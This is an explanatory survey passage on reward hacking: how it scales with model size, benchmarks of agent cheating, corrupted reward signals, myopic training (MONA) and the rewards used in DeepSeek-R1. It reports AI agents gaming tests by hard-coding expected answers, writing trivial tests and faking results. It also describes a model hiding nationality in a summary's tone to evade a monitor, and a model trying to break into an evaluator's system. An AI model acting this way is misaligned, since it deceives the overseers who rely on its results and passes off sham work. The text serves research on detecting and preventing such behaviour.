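In programming, researchers can measure the objective more directly. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to solve programming problems and rewarded them for the share of tests their programs passed. The test suite had gaps that let a program pass without solving the problem. The researchers measured the objective with a complete suite that did not affect the reward. They counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the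 faulty suite and less than 10% of the complete one.

Training with the same budget produced very different results depending on the model's size.

| Parameters | Hacks at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8% |
| 7 billion | 48% |
| 14 billion | 65% |

In the main experiment, which used a 14-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the faulty suite rose to 86%. The proxy helped for the first half of training, raising the pass rate on the complete suite to 49% by about step 100, but that rate then fell to 12%.

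Three model sizes are too few to establish the size threshold that Beigi and colleagues describe. From 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 2.2 doublings, the hack rate rose by 40 percentage points, or 18 per doubling. It rose by 17 points over the next doubling, to 14 billion. A steady rise fits these figures as well as a threshold does. The comparison may also mix models with and without instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The 14-billion-parameter model in the main experiment had been instruction-tuned, but one of the 7-billion-parameter model's scores matches the paper's score for a version that had not.

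Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, also trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in the same way, but on small grid puzzles written as text. In one puzzle, taking a shortcut loses points only when a supervisor is present, but the designer wants the agent never to take it. The two smallest models ended near zero on the designer's hidden score. The better runs at 7 billion parameters reached about 10, and the 14-billion model reached about 25 out of roughly 40, although its training stopped early. At both larger sizes, the visible reward was about 15 points higher than the hidden score. So the largest model still took the shortcut, but it met the designer's objective better than the smaller models did.

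In a second puzzle, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track and gets a reward for crossing certain tiles in the right direction. Models of every size learned to step back and forth over one tile instead. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, this earned them a reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. A much larger reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the puzzle and earned a reward of about 24 and a hidden score of 48.

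The intended behaviour therefore yielded about as much reward as the exploit, perhaps slightly more. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the trained models found the back-and-forth trick at once and never tried a full lap, so training had nothing better to reinforce. Agents exploit this reward error because they explore too little, much as the shallowest planner got stuck at the checkpoint in the corridor. Encouraging the models to explore, in the prompt or through a bonus for randomness, didn't solve the problem.

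### Smaller gaps in stronger coding agents

Commercial models cover a much wider range of ability, but outside researchers can't retrain them and can only test the finished models on tasks with exploitable flaws.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see a full specification and a set of tests, each of which checked one feature. A hidden set of tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as

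gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

Nearly every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, an exam of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, but no model's gap was zero.

The measure mixes exploitation with lack of skill, so this result may not show that stronger models exploit errors less. If every model passes almost all the visible tests, the gap is almost the same as the failure rate on the hidden tests, so a weak programmer who tries honestly will also have a large gap. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent had written each feature separately and the features failed in combination. For this reason, one database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

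One of the rare deliberate cases involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The agent's program stored the expected answers to the visible tests and did no compiling. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent keeps whichever version does best on the visible tests, so it kept the version with stored answers. In this case, the optimisation pressure came partly from the search, not only from the model. Giving agents more search steps did not reliably shrink the gap between visible and hidden test scores.

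Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap also grew with task size, by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Developers tend to give stronger agents longer tasks, so gaps could persist even if each new model does better on any given task.

When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

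### Similar ability, different rates of cheating

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, avoids confusing cheating with lack of skill by checking logs of each agent's actions. The benchmark gives agents data-processing and programming tasks with shortcuts available, such as reading files that contain the answers, altering the scoring code or making up the results of a required step. Automatic rules flag any run in which the agent takes a shortcut. Thaman tested 13 models, all now at least a generation old, and the table shows five of them. The harder versions of the tasks allow the same shortcuts but take more work to complete honestly.

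| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 took shortcuts on the standard versions. Claude Opus 4.5 also solved more tasks than any other model Thaman tested, so stronger models do not always cheat more. Of the 13 models, the six with exploit rates below 1% solved between 76% and 89% of the tasks, and the seven with higher rates solved between 81% and 88%. A model's ability to solve the tasks is therefore a poor predictor of how often it cheats.

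The two DeepSeek models allow a closer comparison because they share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and V3 mainly on examples of good answers. R1-Zero's exploit rate was more than 20 times V3's, and it was higher in all four families of tasks. Thaman calls the comparison observational. All training after the initial stage differs between the two models, so the gap could come from the examples V3 imitated as much as from R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

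All 13 models used exploits more often on the harder versions. Successful honest runs typically took 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the harder ones. Thaman concludes that models turn to exploits when the honest route becomes long compared with the shortcut. If so, greater capability could reduce cheating on a fixed set of tasks, since more of them become easy, but this reduction would disappear whenever people moved on to harder tasks.

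The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skill, where a model has to find hidden text while staying within the task's scope and rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI attributes much of the difference between models to how developers trained them.

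The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. With that many runs, chance alone could move each figure by about three percentage points either way, so the three OpenAI models are hard to tell apart. By contrast, Forkast reports that METR, which tests AI models before release, detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had previously evaluated. A model's rate evidently depends on the tasks and on what the evaluator counts as cheating.

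Even if more capable agents exploit reward errors at the same rate, they can do more harm. In one AISI test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, and AISI says the attempt could have worked against a less secure system. A weaker model might have made as many attempts without posing that risk.

### Finding an exploit and using it

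Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate an agent's ability to find exploits from its tendency to use them. Suppose a model notices an available exploit in 20% of runs and uses half of those it notices, for an exploit rate of 10%. A stronger model might notice one in 90% of runs but use only one in thirty of those, so its exploit rate would be only 3% even though it is much better at finding reward errors.

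Beigi and colleagues have the best evidence that how well a model understands an exploit can differ from how often it uses it. They showed their 14-billion-parameter model a fixed set of programs that passed the faulty tests without solving the problem, and measured how often it could recognize that a program was wrong, predict that the tests would accept it, and explain why they would. By about step 180 of training, the model did all three for 74% of the programs, while 40% of its own solutions exploited the tests.

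They then copied the model and continued training with the complete test suite as the reward. This training on the objective cut the hack rate to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but it hardly changed the model's understanding of the exploits. After 80 steps they brought back the faulty suite, and the hack rate rose above 25% again within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

This fits the pattern in the other experiments. Pan and colleagues trained their agents on the faulty reward and gave them no reason to avoid exploiting it, so larger networks often used their extra ability to do so. Companies train their products in many ways, and some presumably penalise cheating, so a strong model that can find exploits may still not use them. The low rate may not last if later training rewards exploits again.

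Stronger models should also be better at working out what the designer meant. Zhao and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the smaller gaps in SpecBench, which is plausible where the specification states the requirements and the agent fails only by overlooking some of them. But understanding the intention does not prevent exploitation if exploitation earns more reward. Early in Beigi and colleagues' training, the model's reasoning described a hack as wrong in 11% of cases and defended it as correct in 82%. By step 200 the first figure had risen to 74%, and the model was hacking far more often.

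An agent's ability to do the task honestly also matters. A model that can easily write a working compiler has less to gain from faking one. The reasoning behind the ε bound applies here in reverse, since an agent that already earns nearly all the available proxy reward by serving the objective can gain little more from an exploit. This argument fails when the exploit earns more proxy reward than the best honest work, as it did for the cars on the ramp.

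When one company's model cheats less than another's, the comparison alone doesn't show why. The model may not notice the flaw in the reward, it may understand the request better, its developers may have trained it not to cheat, or the task may be easy for it. Comparing a company's newer model with its older one has the same problem, since developers usually change the size, data and training at once.

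### What a controlled test would hold fixed

A proper test would train models of several sizes from one family, all with the same initial training, on the same tasks with the same faulty reward. Researchers would compare the models both after equal numbers of steps and at equal distances from their starting points. Gao and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues may disagree partly because they compared models differently in this respect. Researchers would also repeat each run several times, because a 14-billion-parameter model in Çağatan and Zhao's study solved a puzzle in one run but did not do so reliably in others.

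They would also train a second copy of each model on the objective itself. The loss caused by the reward error is then

loss = J(trained on the objective) − J(trained on the proxy)

where J is the score on the objective for models of the same size. This separates exploitation from lack of skill, which the SpecBench gap can't do. A small model might score 30 with the objective as its reward and 25 with the proxy, while a large one scores 80 and 50. The large model would still be the better of the two, as in the supervisor puzzle, but the reward error would cost its designer six times as much.

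To explain the loss, the researchers would need to measure each model's abilities separately. They could ask each model to look for flaws in the reward, ask it what the designer wanted, and test how often it solves the tasks when no exploit is available. Some tasks should stay the same for every model size, and others should get harder as size increases so that each model solves the same share honestly. Otherwise larger models may look more honest only because they find the tasks easier.

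Finally, half of the models at each size would get the same training against cheating before they saw the faulty reward. If the loss grew with size only in the half without this training, greater capability would be dangerous mainly when developers neglect the training. If the loss grew in both halves, the training would not fully offset the effect of size, and developers would have to correct the reward itself as their models improved.

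## When does a very capable agent still need a different reward?

Sorg's result about unbounded agents assumes that the agent receives the objective as its reward and that nobody else reacts to that reward. When either assumption fails, making the agent more capable does not fix the problem, and it can strengthen the case for a different reward. A defender of the result can reply in each case that a correctly stated objective would have covered the problem, though this is more convincing for some problems than for others.

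### A reward signal that can be wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. They model such cases by giving each state two rewards. The true reward is what the designer cares about, and the observed reward is what reaches the agent. A corruption function C connects them:

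observed reward in s = C(s, true reward in s)

C leaves the reward unchanged in most rooms, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The agent never sees the true reward, but it is judged by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew everything about its world from the start.

Their main impossibility result is that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, no agent can guarantee a regret below half that of the worst possible agent. For example, suppose baking cakes is worth 1 per step and showering is worth 0 in one world, the values are reversed in another, and a broken sensor gives the same readings in both. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart, so it spends the same fraction f of its time baking in each. It loses 1 − f per step in the world where baking is good and f per step in the world where showering is good,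 and at least one of these losses is a half or more. The worst possible robot loses 1 per step. A more capable robot would do no better, because the readings don't show which world it is in.

Real sensors rarely fail in every possible way, so the researchers also studied a much easier problem. They limited the number of corrupt states, let the agent reach any state and stay there, and made high true rewards common. Even so, they proved that for some sets of possible worlds, an agent that maximises observed reward has a long-run regret of 1 − 1/|S| per step, where |S| is the number of states. With 100 states, the regret is 0.99 per step, out of a maximum of 1.

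More surprisingly, the same is true of an agent that maximises expected true reward and uses the readings only as evidence. After visiting every state, this agent settles on the reading it estimates is most likely to go with a high true reward. If a corrupt state shows that reading, the agent may stay there forever and collect no true reward.

This agent's failure is consistent with Sorg's result, even though the agent has the right goal and unlimited computing power, because the two results measure different things. No other agent collects more true reward on average across the worlds this agent considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The regret describes its performance in the least favourable of those worlds.

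### Checking one reading against another

In the standard setup, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in that state. If it observes a reward of 1 in the shower, no observation from another state can contradict that. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that can learn about one state's reward while in another, for example by asking a person in the kitchen what showering is worth.

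Suppose a robot knows that its sensor fails in at most one of two rooms, and the sensor reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the bathroom. Both readings could be right, but the bathroom could also be worth 0 if the sensor fails there, or the kitchen could be worth 1 if it fails in the kitchen. Now suppose the robot can ask about both rooms from either one, and each time the answers are 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the bathroom. Any other pair of values would mean that the sensor was wrong in both rooms, which the robot knows is impossible, so it can safely choose the bathroom.

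The general theorem works by majority vote. If at most q states are corrupt, and the agent can learn about each state's reward from more than 2q states, the correct readings always outnumber the false ones. With 10 corrupt states, learning about each reward from 21 states is enough. A single state is also enough if the designer has made sure it is safe, such as the laboratory where the robot was built. Under either condition, the regret per step of the agent that maximises expected true reward falls to zero in the long run.

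Everitt and colleagues think that careful human evaluations and stories about human values could meet these conditions. They are less hopeful about inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers the objective by watching a person act, because a person's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. The theorem also assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the information. If human evaluators make the same mistake wherever the agent asks them, a majority vote will produce the same mistake.

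An agent without richer data can partly protect itself by not maximising. Everitt and colleagues tested a quantilising agent, which finds all the states with an observed reward above some threshold, picks one at random and stays there. Their test world had 25 tiles. A few goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The table gives average rewards per step over 100 runs.

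| Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Quantilising, with a threshold of 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The Q-learning agent found the corrupt tile and spent almost all its time there. The quantilising agent usually chose a goal tile because there were more of them, though in an unlucky run it could still end up on the corrupt one. A designer could get much the same effect by capping the reward at 0.8, so that the goal tiles and the corrupt tile all give the same reward. An agent that chooses randomly among tiles with equal rewards will then usually pick a goal. The cap helps a strong maximiser most, since a weak one might never have found the corrupt tile. It would help much less if good states were rarer than corrupt ones.

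### Reading the designer's reward as evidence

Even when an agent's sensors work perfectly, its reward can be wrong because the designer wrote the wrong one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues, but treats the designer as bounded rather than the agent. The designer tests rewards in the situations that come to mind, chooses one that produces good behaviour there, and overlooks other situations. The agent must then infer from the stated reward what the designer probably wanted.

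The agent assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(stated reward | objective) ∝ exp(β × expected score on the objective in training)

The score measures the behaviour that the stated reward produces, and β is the agent's estimate of how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent uses Bayes' rule to turn these into a probability for each possible objective.

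Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea with a robot that must cross a grid to reach a target. The designer prefers dirt paths to grass and has never thought about lava, so the training map contains none. The test maps are 5% lava. An agent that takes its reward literally has no penalty for lava and may drive straight through it. An agent that reasons about the designer recognises that any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so it can't tell from the stated reward whether lava is safe.

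An agent that is uncertain about the objective may still cross lava if it maximises its expected score. Suppose a shortcut through lava saves 4 points, and the agent thinks crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or +20. The average is 0, so the agent takes the shortcut to save the 4 points. The tested agent instead sampled possible objectives and chose a route that did well under the worst of them. It entered lava less often than an agent that took the stated reward literally, even when it wasn't told the terrain type and had only 50 raw sensor readings. Both agents did worse when the stated reward depended on a classifier that sometimes mistook lava for the target.

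The same caution makes the agent avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The method also requires that the objectives the agent considers include a reasonable approximation of the true one. The researchers expect agents will often have to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### Would stating the objective correctly solve this?

A defender of Sorg's result can say that the faulty signal was never the designer's objective. If the robot received the true reward, no other reward could improve on it, and the robot would have no reason to stay in the shower.

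A very capable agent should pursue the designer's objective and use the reward signal only as evidence of what that objective is. The lava example also supports this. If the designer's objective heavily penalizes lava and never rewards it, the agent might consider values of −20 and 0 equally likely. The average is −10, which outweighs the 4 points saved by crossing, so the agent goes around without any special rule about worst cases.

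However, the reply leaves open how the designer can give the agent the objective. Everitt and colleagues' impossibility result applies even to an agent whose goal is exactly right, because the agent lacks information that a better-worded goal cannot supply. When the designer can't provide enough independent evidence, a capped reward or a cautious planner may do better in practice than a strong agent maximising the available signal.

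### Rewarding only the next step

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the agent from planning for later rewards at all. It targets exploits that take several steps, where no single step earns the extra reward by itself. In one experiment, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program, which is rewarded for passing those tests.

After ordinary training, the model learned to make its own tests trivial. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The reward included a small penalty for long programs, and leaving out the sorting command saved eight characters, which reduced the penalty by 0.016. Neither step alone would have raised the reward, because easy tests earn nothing extra without a program that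 passes them, and the shorter program would have failed proper tests.

An ordinary agent learns such plans because the reward for the program also reinforces the choice of tests. Farquhar and colleagues prevent this with a method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The agent maximises only the reward for its present action plus an overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must give this approval without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn to take actions that help much later, but only if the overseer can see why they should. In the programming experiment, the model trained this way used the sorting command.

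Farquhar and colleagues also prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward when it chooses an action, whereas the myopic agent has an incentive to influence only the immediate result and the approval for that action. The myopic agent may still try to mislead the overseer about the present action, but it gains nothing by preparing an exploit for later.

### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

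Another of their experiments measures the trade-off. A language model reads a loan application, writes a summary, and then accepts or rejects the application using only the summary. It earns a reward of 1 if its decision matches a recorded answer and −1 if it doesn't. The designer wants decisions that ignore nationality, and a monitor penalises any summary that mentions it.

The researchers built the data so that this rule is costly. Whether the applicant's income exceeds expenses predicts the recorded answer 70% of the time, while nationality predicts it every time. The best average score without using nationality is therefore

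0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

An agent that uses nationality can score 1. The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. The recorded answers always rejected English applicants, and the agent had learned to describe them more negatively than Welsh applicants with the same finances, then base its decision on the tone of the description. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The myopic agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

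Both agents received the same rewards, so the difference came from whether the reward for the decision also shaped the summary. The ordinary agent hid the information in the tone even in a run where the researchers had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

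A third experiment, Camera Dropbox, has a longer sequence of steps. An agent on a four-by-four grid is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera then detects the box and ends the episode. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The myopic agent's rates were 0% and 99.9%.

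The Camera Dropbox result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the approval came from a reward that described the objective correctly, including a penalty for the extra box. A designer who had that reward could have given it to an ordinary agent. The loan experiment is more informative because neither agent had access to a better reward than the other.

### What short-sightedness costs

The myopic agent gives up any good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues' example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably have disapproved of it, and a myopic agent would have had difficulty learning it.

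How well the myopic agent performs depends on the quality of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent behaves optimally if the approval equals the value the best possible policy would obtain from the next state onwards. If the approval equals the value an expert would obtain, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and may do better because it can choose the best next action even where the expert would not.

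These theorems use the value of a state as a reward, which failed badly in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example. It doesn't cause the same problem here because a myopic agent doesn't add up later rewards, so it has no reason to stay in a state to collect its reward repeatedly.

Overseers in practice will be far from perfect, but trying to improve their judgement by letting them see what happens next can bring the exploit back. In a version of the loan experiment, the approval for a summary depended on the decision a separate, fixed model made after reading it. The agent learned to influence that model through the summary's tone, and nationality again affected the decisions.

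Heath tried to replace the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with approval from a simple learned model. The best run showed no exploitation, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. An agent that can hardly push a box has little chance to block a camera, so the experiment doesn't yet show whether learned approval is safe.

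Myopic training also doesn't prevent single-step exploits, such as writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid longer exploits either, since an agent can stumble into one whose early steps look good.

### Does the case for short-sightedness grow with capability?

In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, the best discount factor rose towards the designer's as the agent gained data, so short-sightedness compensated for a lack of data. Farquhar and colleagues instead recommend short-sightedness for agents so capable that people can no longer evaluate their plans. A weak agent rarely finds a long exploit that its overseer can't detect, and in early 2025 they thought that monitoring and correcting the reward was enough for the systems of the time.

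But myopic training can also forgo more benefits as agents grow more capable, because a stronger agent can find more excellent strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, as well as more harmful ones. If far-sighted training would gain a designer 5 points from unfamiliar good strategies and lose 2 from undetected exploits, the designer should accept the exploits. If a stronger agent would gain 20 and lose 50, the designer should choose myopic training. The case for myopic training may grow with capability, but no experiment has measured how these gains and losses change as agents improve.

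A correctly stated objective would again remove the problem in principle. If the reward for loan decisions fully reflected the designer's wish to ignore nationality, a far-sighted agent would have no reason to hide nationality in the summary, so myopic training isn't a counterexample to Sorg's result. But this is little help in practice, because myopic training is meant for designers who can't fully state the objective or detect every violation. They have to choose between a far-sighted agent with a flawed reward and a short-sighted one, and Sorg's result doesn't establish which is better.

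### When rivals react to the reward

The strongest exception arises even if the designer knows the objective exactly and a perfectly rational agent receives it without error. Economists have studied it since the 1980s as strategic delegation. John Vickers showed in 1985 that a firm's owner can earn more profit by giving the manager a goal other than profit.

Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. Each firm's agent chooses a quantity, q₁ or q₂, without seeing the other's choice, and the market sets the price:

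price = 12 − q₁ − q₂

Each owner wants profit, which is price times quantity. If both agents maximise profit, agent 1's best quantity is (12 − q₂)/2 and agent 2's is (12 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold when each agent produces 4. The price is then 4, and each owner earns 16.

Now suppose owner 1 adds a bonus of 3 to the agent's reward for every unit sold. The bonus is only a number in the reward, so it costs the owner nothing. Agent 1 now behaves as if the price were 3 higher, and its best quantity becomes (15 − q₂)/2. Agent 2 can see the bonus and expects agent 1 to produce more, so it produces less. Agent 1 ends up producing 6 units and agent 2 produces 3, the price falls to 3, and owner 1 earns 18. No other bonus would earn owner 1 more against a rival that maximises profit.

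| Rewards | q₁ | q₂ | Price | Owner 1's profit | Owner 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only, for both | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Visible bonus of 3 for agent 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Hidden bonus of 3 for agent 1 | 5.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 13.75 | 10 |
| Visible bonus of 2.4 for both | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 11.52 |

The bonus helps agent 1's owner only if agent 2 knows about it, because the gain comes entirely from agent 2's decision to produce less. If the bonus is hidden, agent 2 still produces 4, agent 1 oversupplies the market, and agent 1's owner earns less than if the reward were profit.

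The rival also has to be able to verify the bonus. If owner 1 announces a bonus of 3 but secretly rewards the agent for profit, a trusting rival produces 3, agent 1 produces 4.5, and owner 1 earns 20.25. Lying would earn owner 1 even more than keeping the promise, so a sensible rival ignores announcements it can't check.

Owner 2 can also use a bonus. When both owners choose their bonuses at the same time, each picks 2.4 and earns 11.52, well below the 16 each would earn if neither used one. Each owner's best choice is still a reward that differs from profit, because an owner who went back to rewarding profit alone while the other kept the bonus would earn only 10.24.

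### How general is the effect?

The best change to the reward depends on how the firms compete. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found that when firms compete on price with differentiated products, owners give managers less than the full marginal profit, which makes the managers less eager to sell. Sklivas (1987) found that delegation makes firms behave more competitively when they choose quantities and more like a cartel when they choose prices.

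For example, suppose the number of units each firm sells is 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Two agents that maximise profit each charge 4 and earn 32. If both owners can add a visible penalty for each unit sold to their agent's reward, each chooses a penalty of about 0.55. Both agents then charge about 4.36, and each owner earns about 33.3. Both owners gain by giving their agents a reward that differs from their own objective, and customers pay higher prices.

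Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, prove a much more general result. In almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions of a player's payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player. They conclude that if more successful types spread, evolution will not in general produce players who simply maximise their payoffs. Samuelson and Swinkels reached a different conclusion about well-informed agents partly because their model rules out other players reacting to an agent's distortion.

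Heifetz and colleagues also show that payoff maximisers need not prevail when players observe one another's preferences imperfectly. In the quantity example, suppose agent 2 has an even chance of seeing agent 1's bonus and assumes there is none if it sees nothing. Agent 1 doesn't know whether agent 2 saw it. The best bonus falls from 3 to about 1.17, and owner 1 earns 16.33 on average, slightly more than the 16 it would earn without a bonus.

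Making the agents more capable doesn't remove the gain, since both agents in these examples already respond perfectly. A more capable rival may even increase the gain, because a rival gives way only if it understands the bonus and can work out how to respond.

### Could the agent make the commitment itself?

An agent rewarded only for profit earns 16, however capable it is, while one with a visible bonus earns 18. This is an exception to Sorg's result, which is about the agent's reward. A defender of the result can point out that owner 1 wants profit in every row of the table, and that choosing the reward is one more move in the game, which the owner makes to maximise profit. That is true of the owner's objective, but the owner still has to give the agent a different one to earn the extra profit.

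The profit-maximising agent can't get the same result by promising to produce 6. If the rival believed the promise and produced 3, the agent would do better to produce 4.5, so the rival has no reason to believe it. The bonus works because it changes which output the agent will prefer when it chooses how much to produce.

The reply succeeds if the agent can commit itself in advance. An agent that could sign an enforceable contract to produce 6, or visibly and permanently change its own reward, would do so to maximise profit, and would earn the same 18. Its designer could safely reward it for profit alone. Whether an agent can do this depends on whether contracts are enforceable, what rivals can inspect and whether anyone can secretly reverse the change. The agent's skill at maximising its reward doesn't determine any of these.

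## Which rewards are used to train frontier language models?

When a program can check a language model's answer, developers who publish their methods now mostly reward the final result and let the model work out how to reach it. They still add other terms, such as a reward for reasoning in one language, and they use language models to grade work that no program can check. Whether these rewards are converging to the designer's objective depends on the purpose of each term. A term that helps a weak model learn should become unnecessary as models improve, but one that expresses something the designer wants, or that blocks an exploit, may have to stay.

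### Rewards for results and rewards for steps

An outcome reward depends only on the model's final output. In mathematics, a program typically compares the model's answer with a reference answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the designer cares only about the answer, this reward is the objective itself. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such rewards are still proxies, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess gets the reward a quarter of the time.

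For programming, the outcome reward usually comes from running the model's program on tests. Passing them is a proxy for correctness, since any finite set of tests can have gaps. For proofs, a reward from a formal proof checker such as Lean comes closer to the objective. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a reward for the result also covers the reasoning. However, the formal statement may not capture what the mathematician meant.

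A process reward scores the intermediate steps of a solution. It usually comes from a process reward model, a network that developers train to judge whether each step is sound. The process reward is an auxiliary reward, like the queen bonus in chess, if the designer can already check the final answer, and a proxy if the designer has no other signal.

### What DeepSeek rewarded

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an unusually detailed account of a large model's rewards. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers, using the reward

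reward = accuracy + format

with equal weight on both terms. The accuracy term came from answer matching and program tests. The format term required the model to put its reasoning between special markers. The report's introduction describes the reward as based solely on correct answers, which leaves out the format term.

DeepSeek decided against learned reward models for these problems, whether they scored results or steps. It had observed that models exploit such reward models during large-scale training, and retraining the reward models would have taken more computing and complicated the process. DeepSeek did not argue that its model had become too capable to benefit from hints, so the choice is only weak evidence for Sorg's inference.

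With this simple reward, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The model also began to write much longer solutions and recheck its work more often, although the reward had no term for either behavior. Its base model had 671 billion parameters and had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so a smaller model might not have developed these behaviors on its own.

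The reward also had limits. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness was hard to determine, and it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long. For thousands of competition problems without public tests, it had another model write programs that generated tests, then kept only the valid tests that caught known wrong solutions. These tests may still miss mistakes that don't appear in those solutions.

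R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For its next model, R1, DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek tested this term on a separate model with 7 billion parameters. Without the term, the model increasingly mixed languages during training. With it, the model's language stayed consistent, and it did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. DeepSeek summarises this in the report's main text as a slight loss of performance, but the loss appeared only on the coding benchmark. DeepSeek did not repeat the comparison at R1's full size.

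R1 also had to answer general questions, where no rule can check the result, so DeepSeek used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer use may lead to reward hacking. In one run, the score from the helpfulness model kept rising while the language model got worse at competitive programming.

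The table compares R1-Zero with R1 before and after that final stage.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 before the final stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of answers) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (quality of answers) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Training with a reward for correct answers had produced a model that was strong at mathematics but followed instructions poorly. The later stages used a mixture of examples and rewards to fix this, and performance in mathematics barely changed. The gain on ArenaHard may overstate the improvement, since a language model judges that benchmark and DeepSeek had built its helpfulness reward using the same style of prompt.

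According to *GLM-5* (2026), the developers of the open-weight Chinese GLM models also used outcome supervision, which trains agents on their results. They combined it with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, to train the agents in GLM-4.5. For GLM-5, they added algorithms for learning from longer interactions.

### Why a strong model can learn from results alone

DeepSeek's learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, shows how ability reduces the need for hints. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. The algorithm turns each answer's reward into an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer:

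advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
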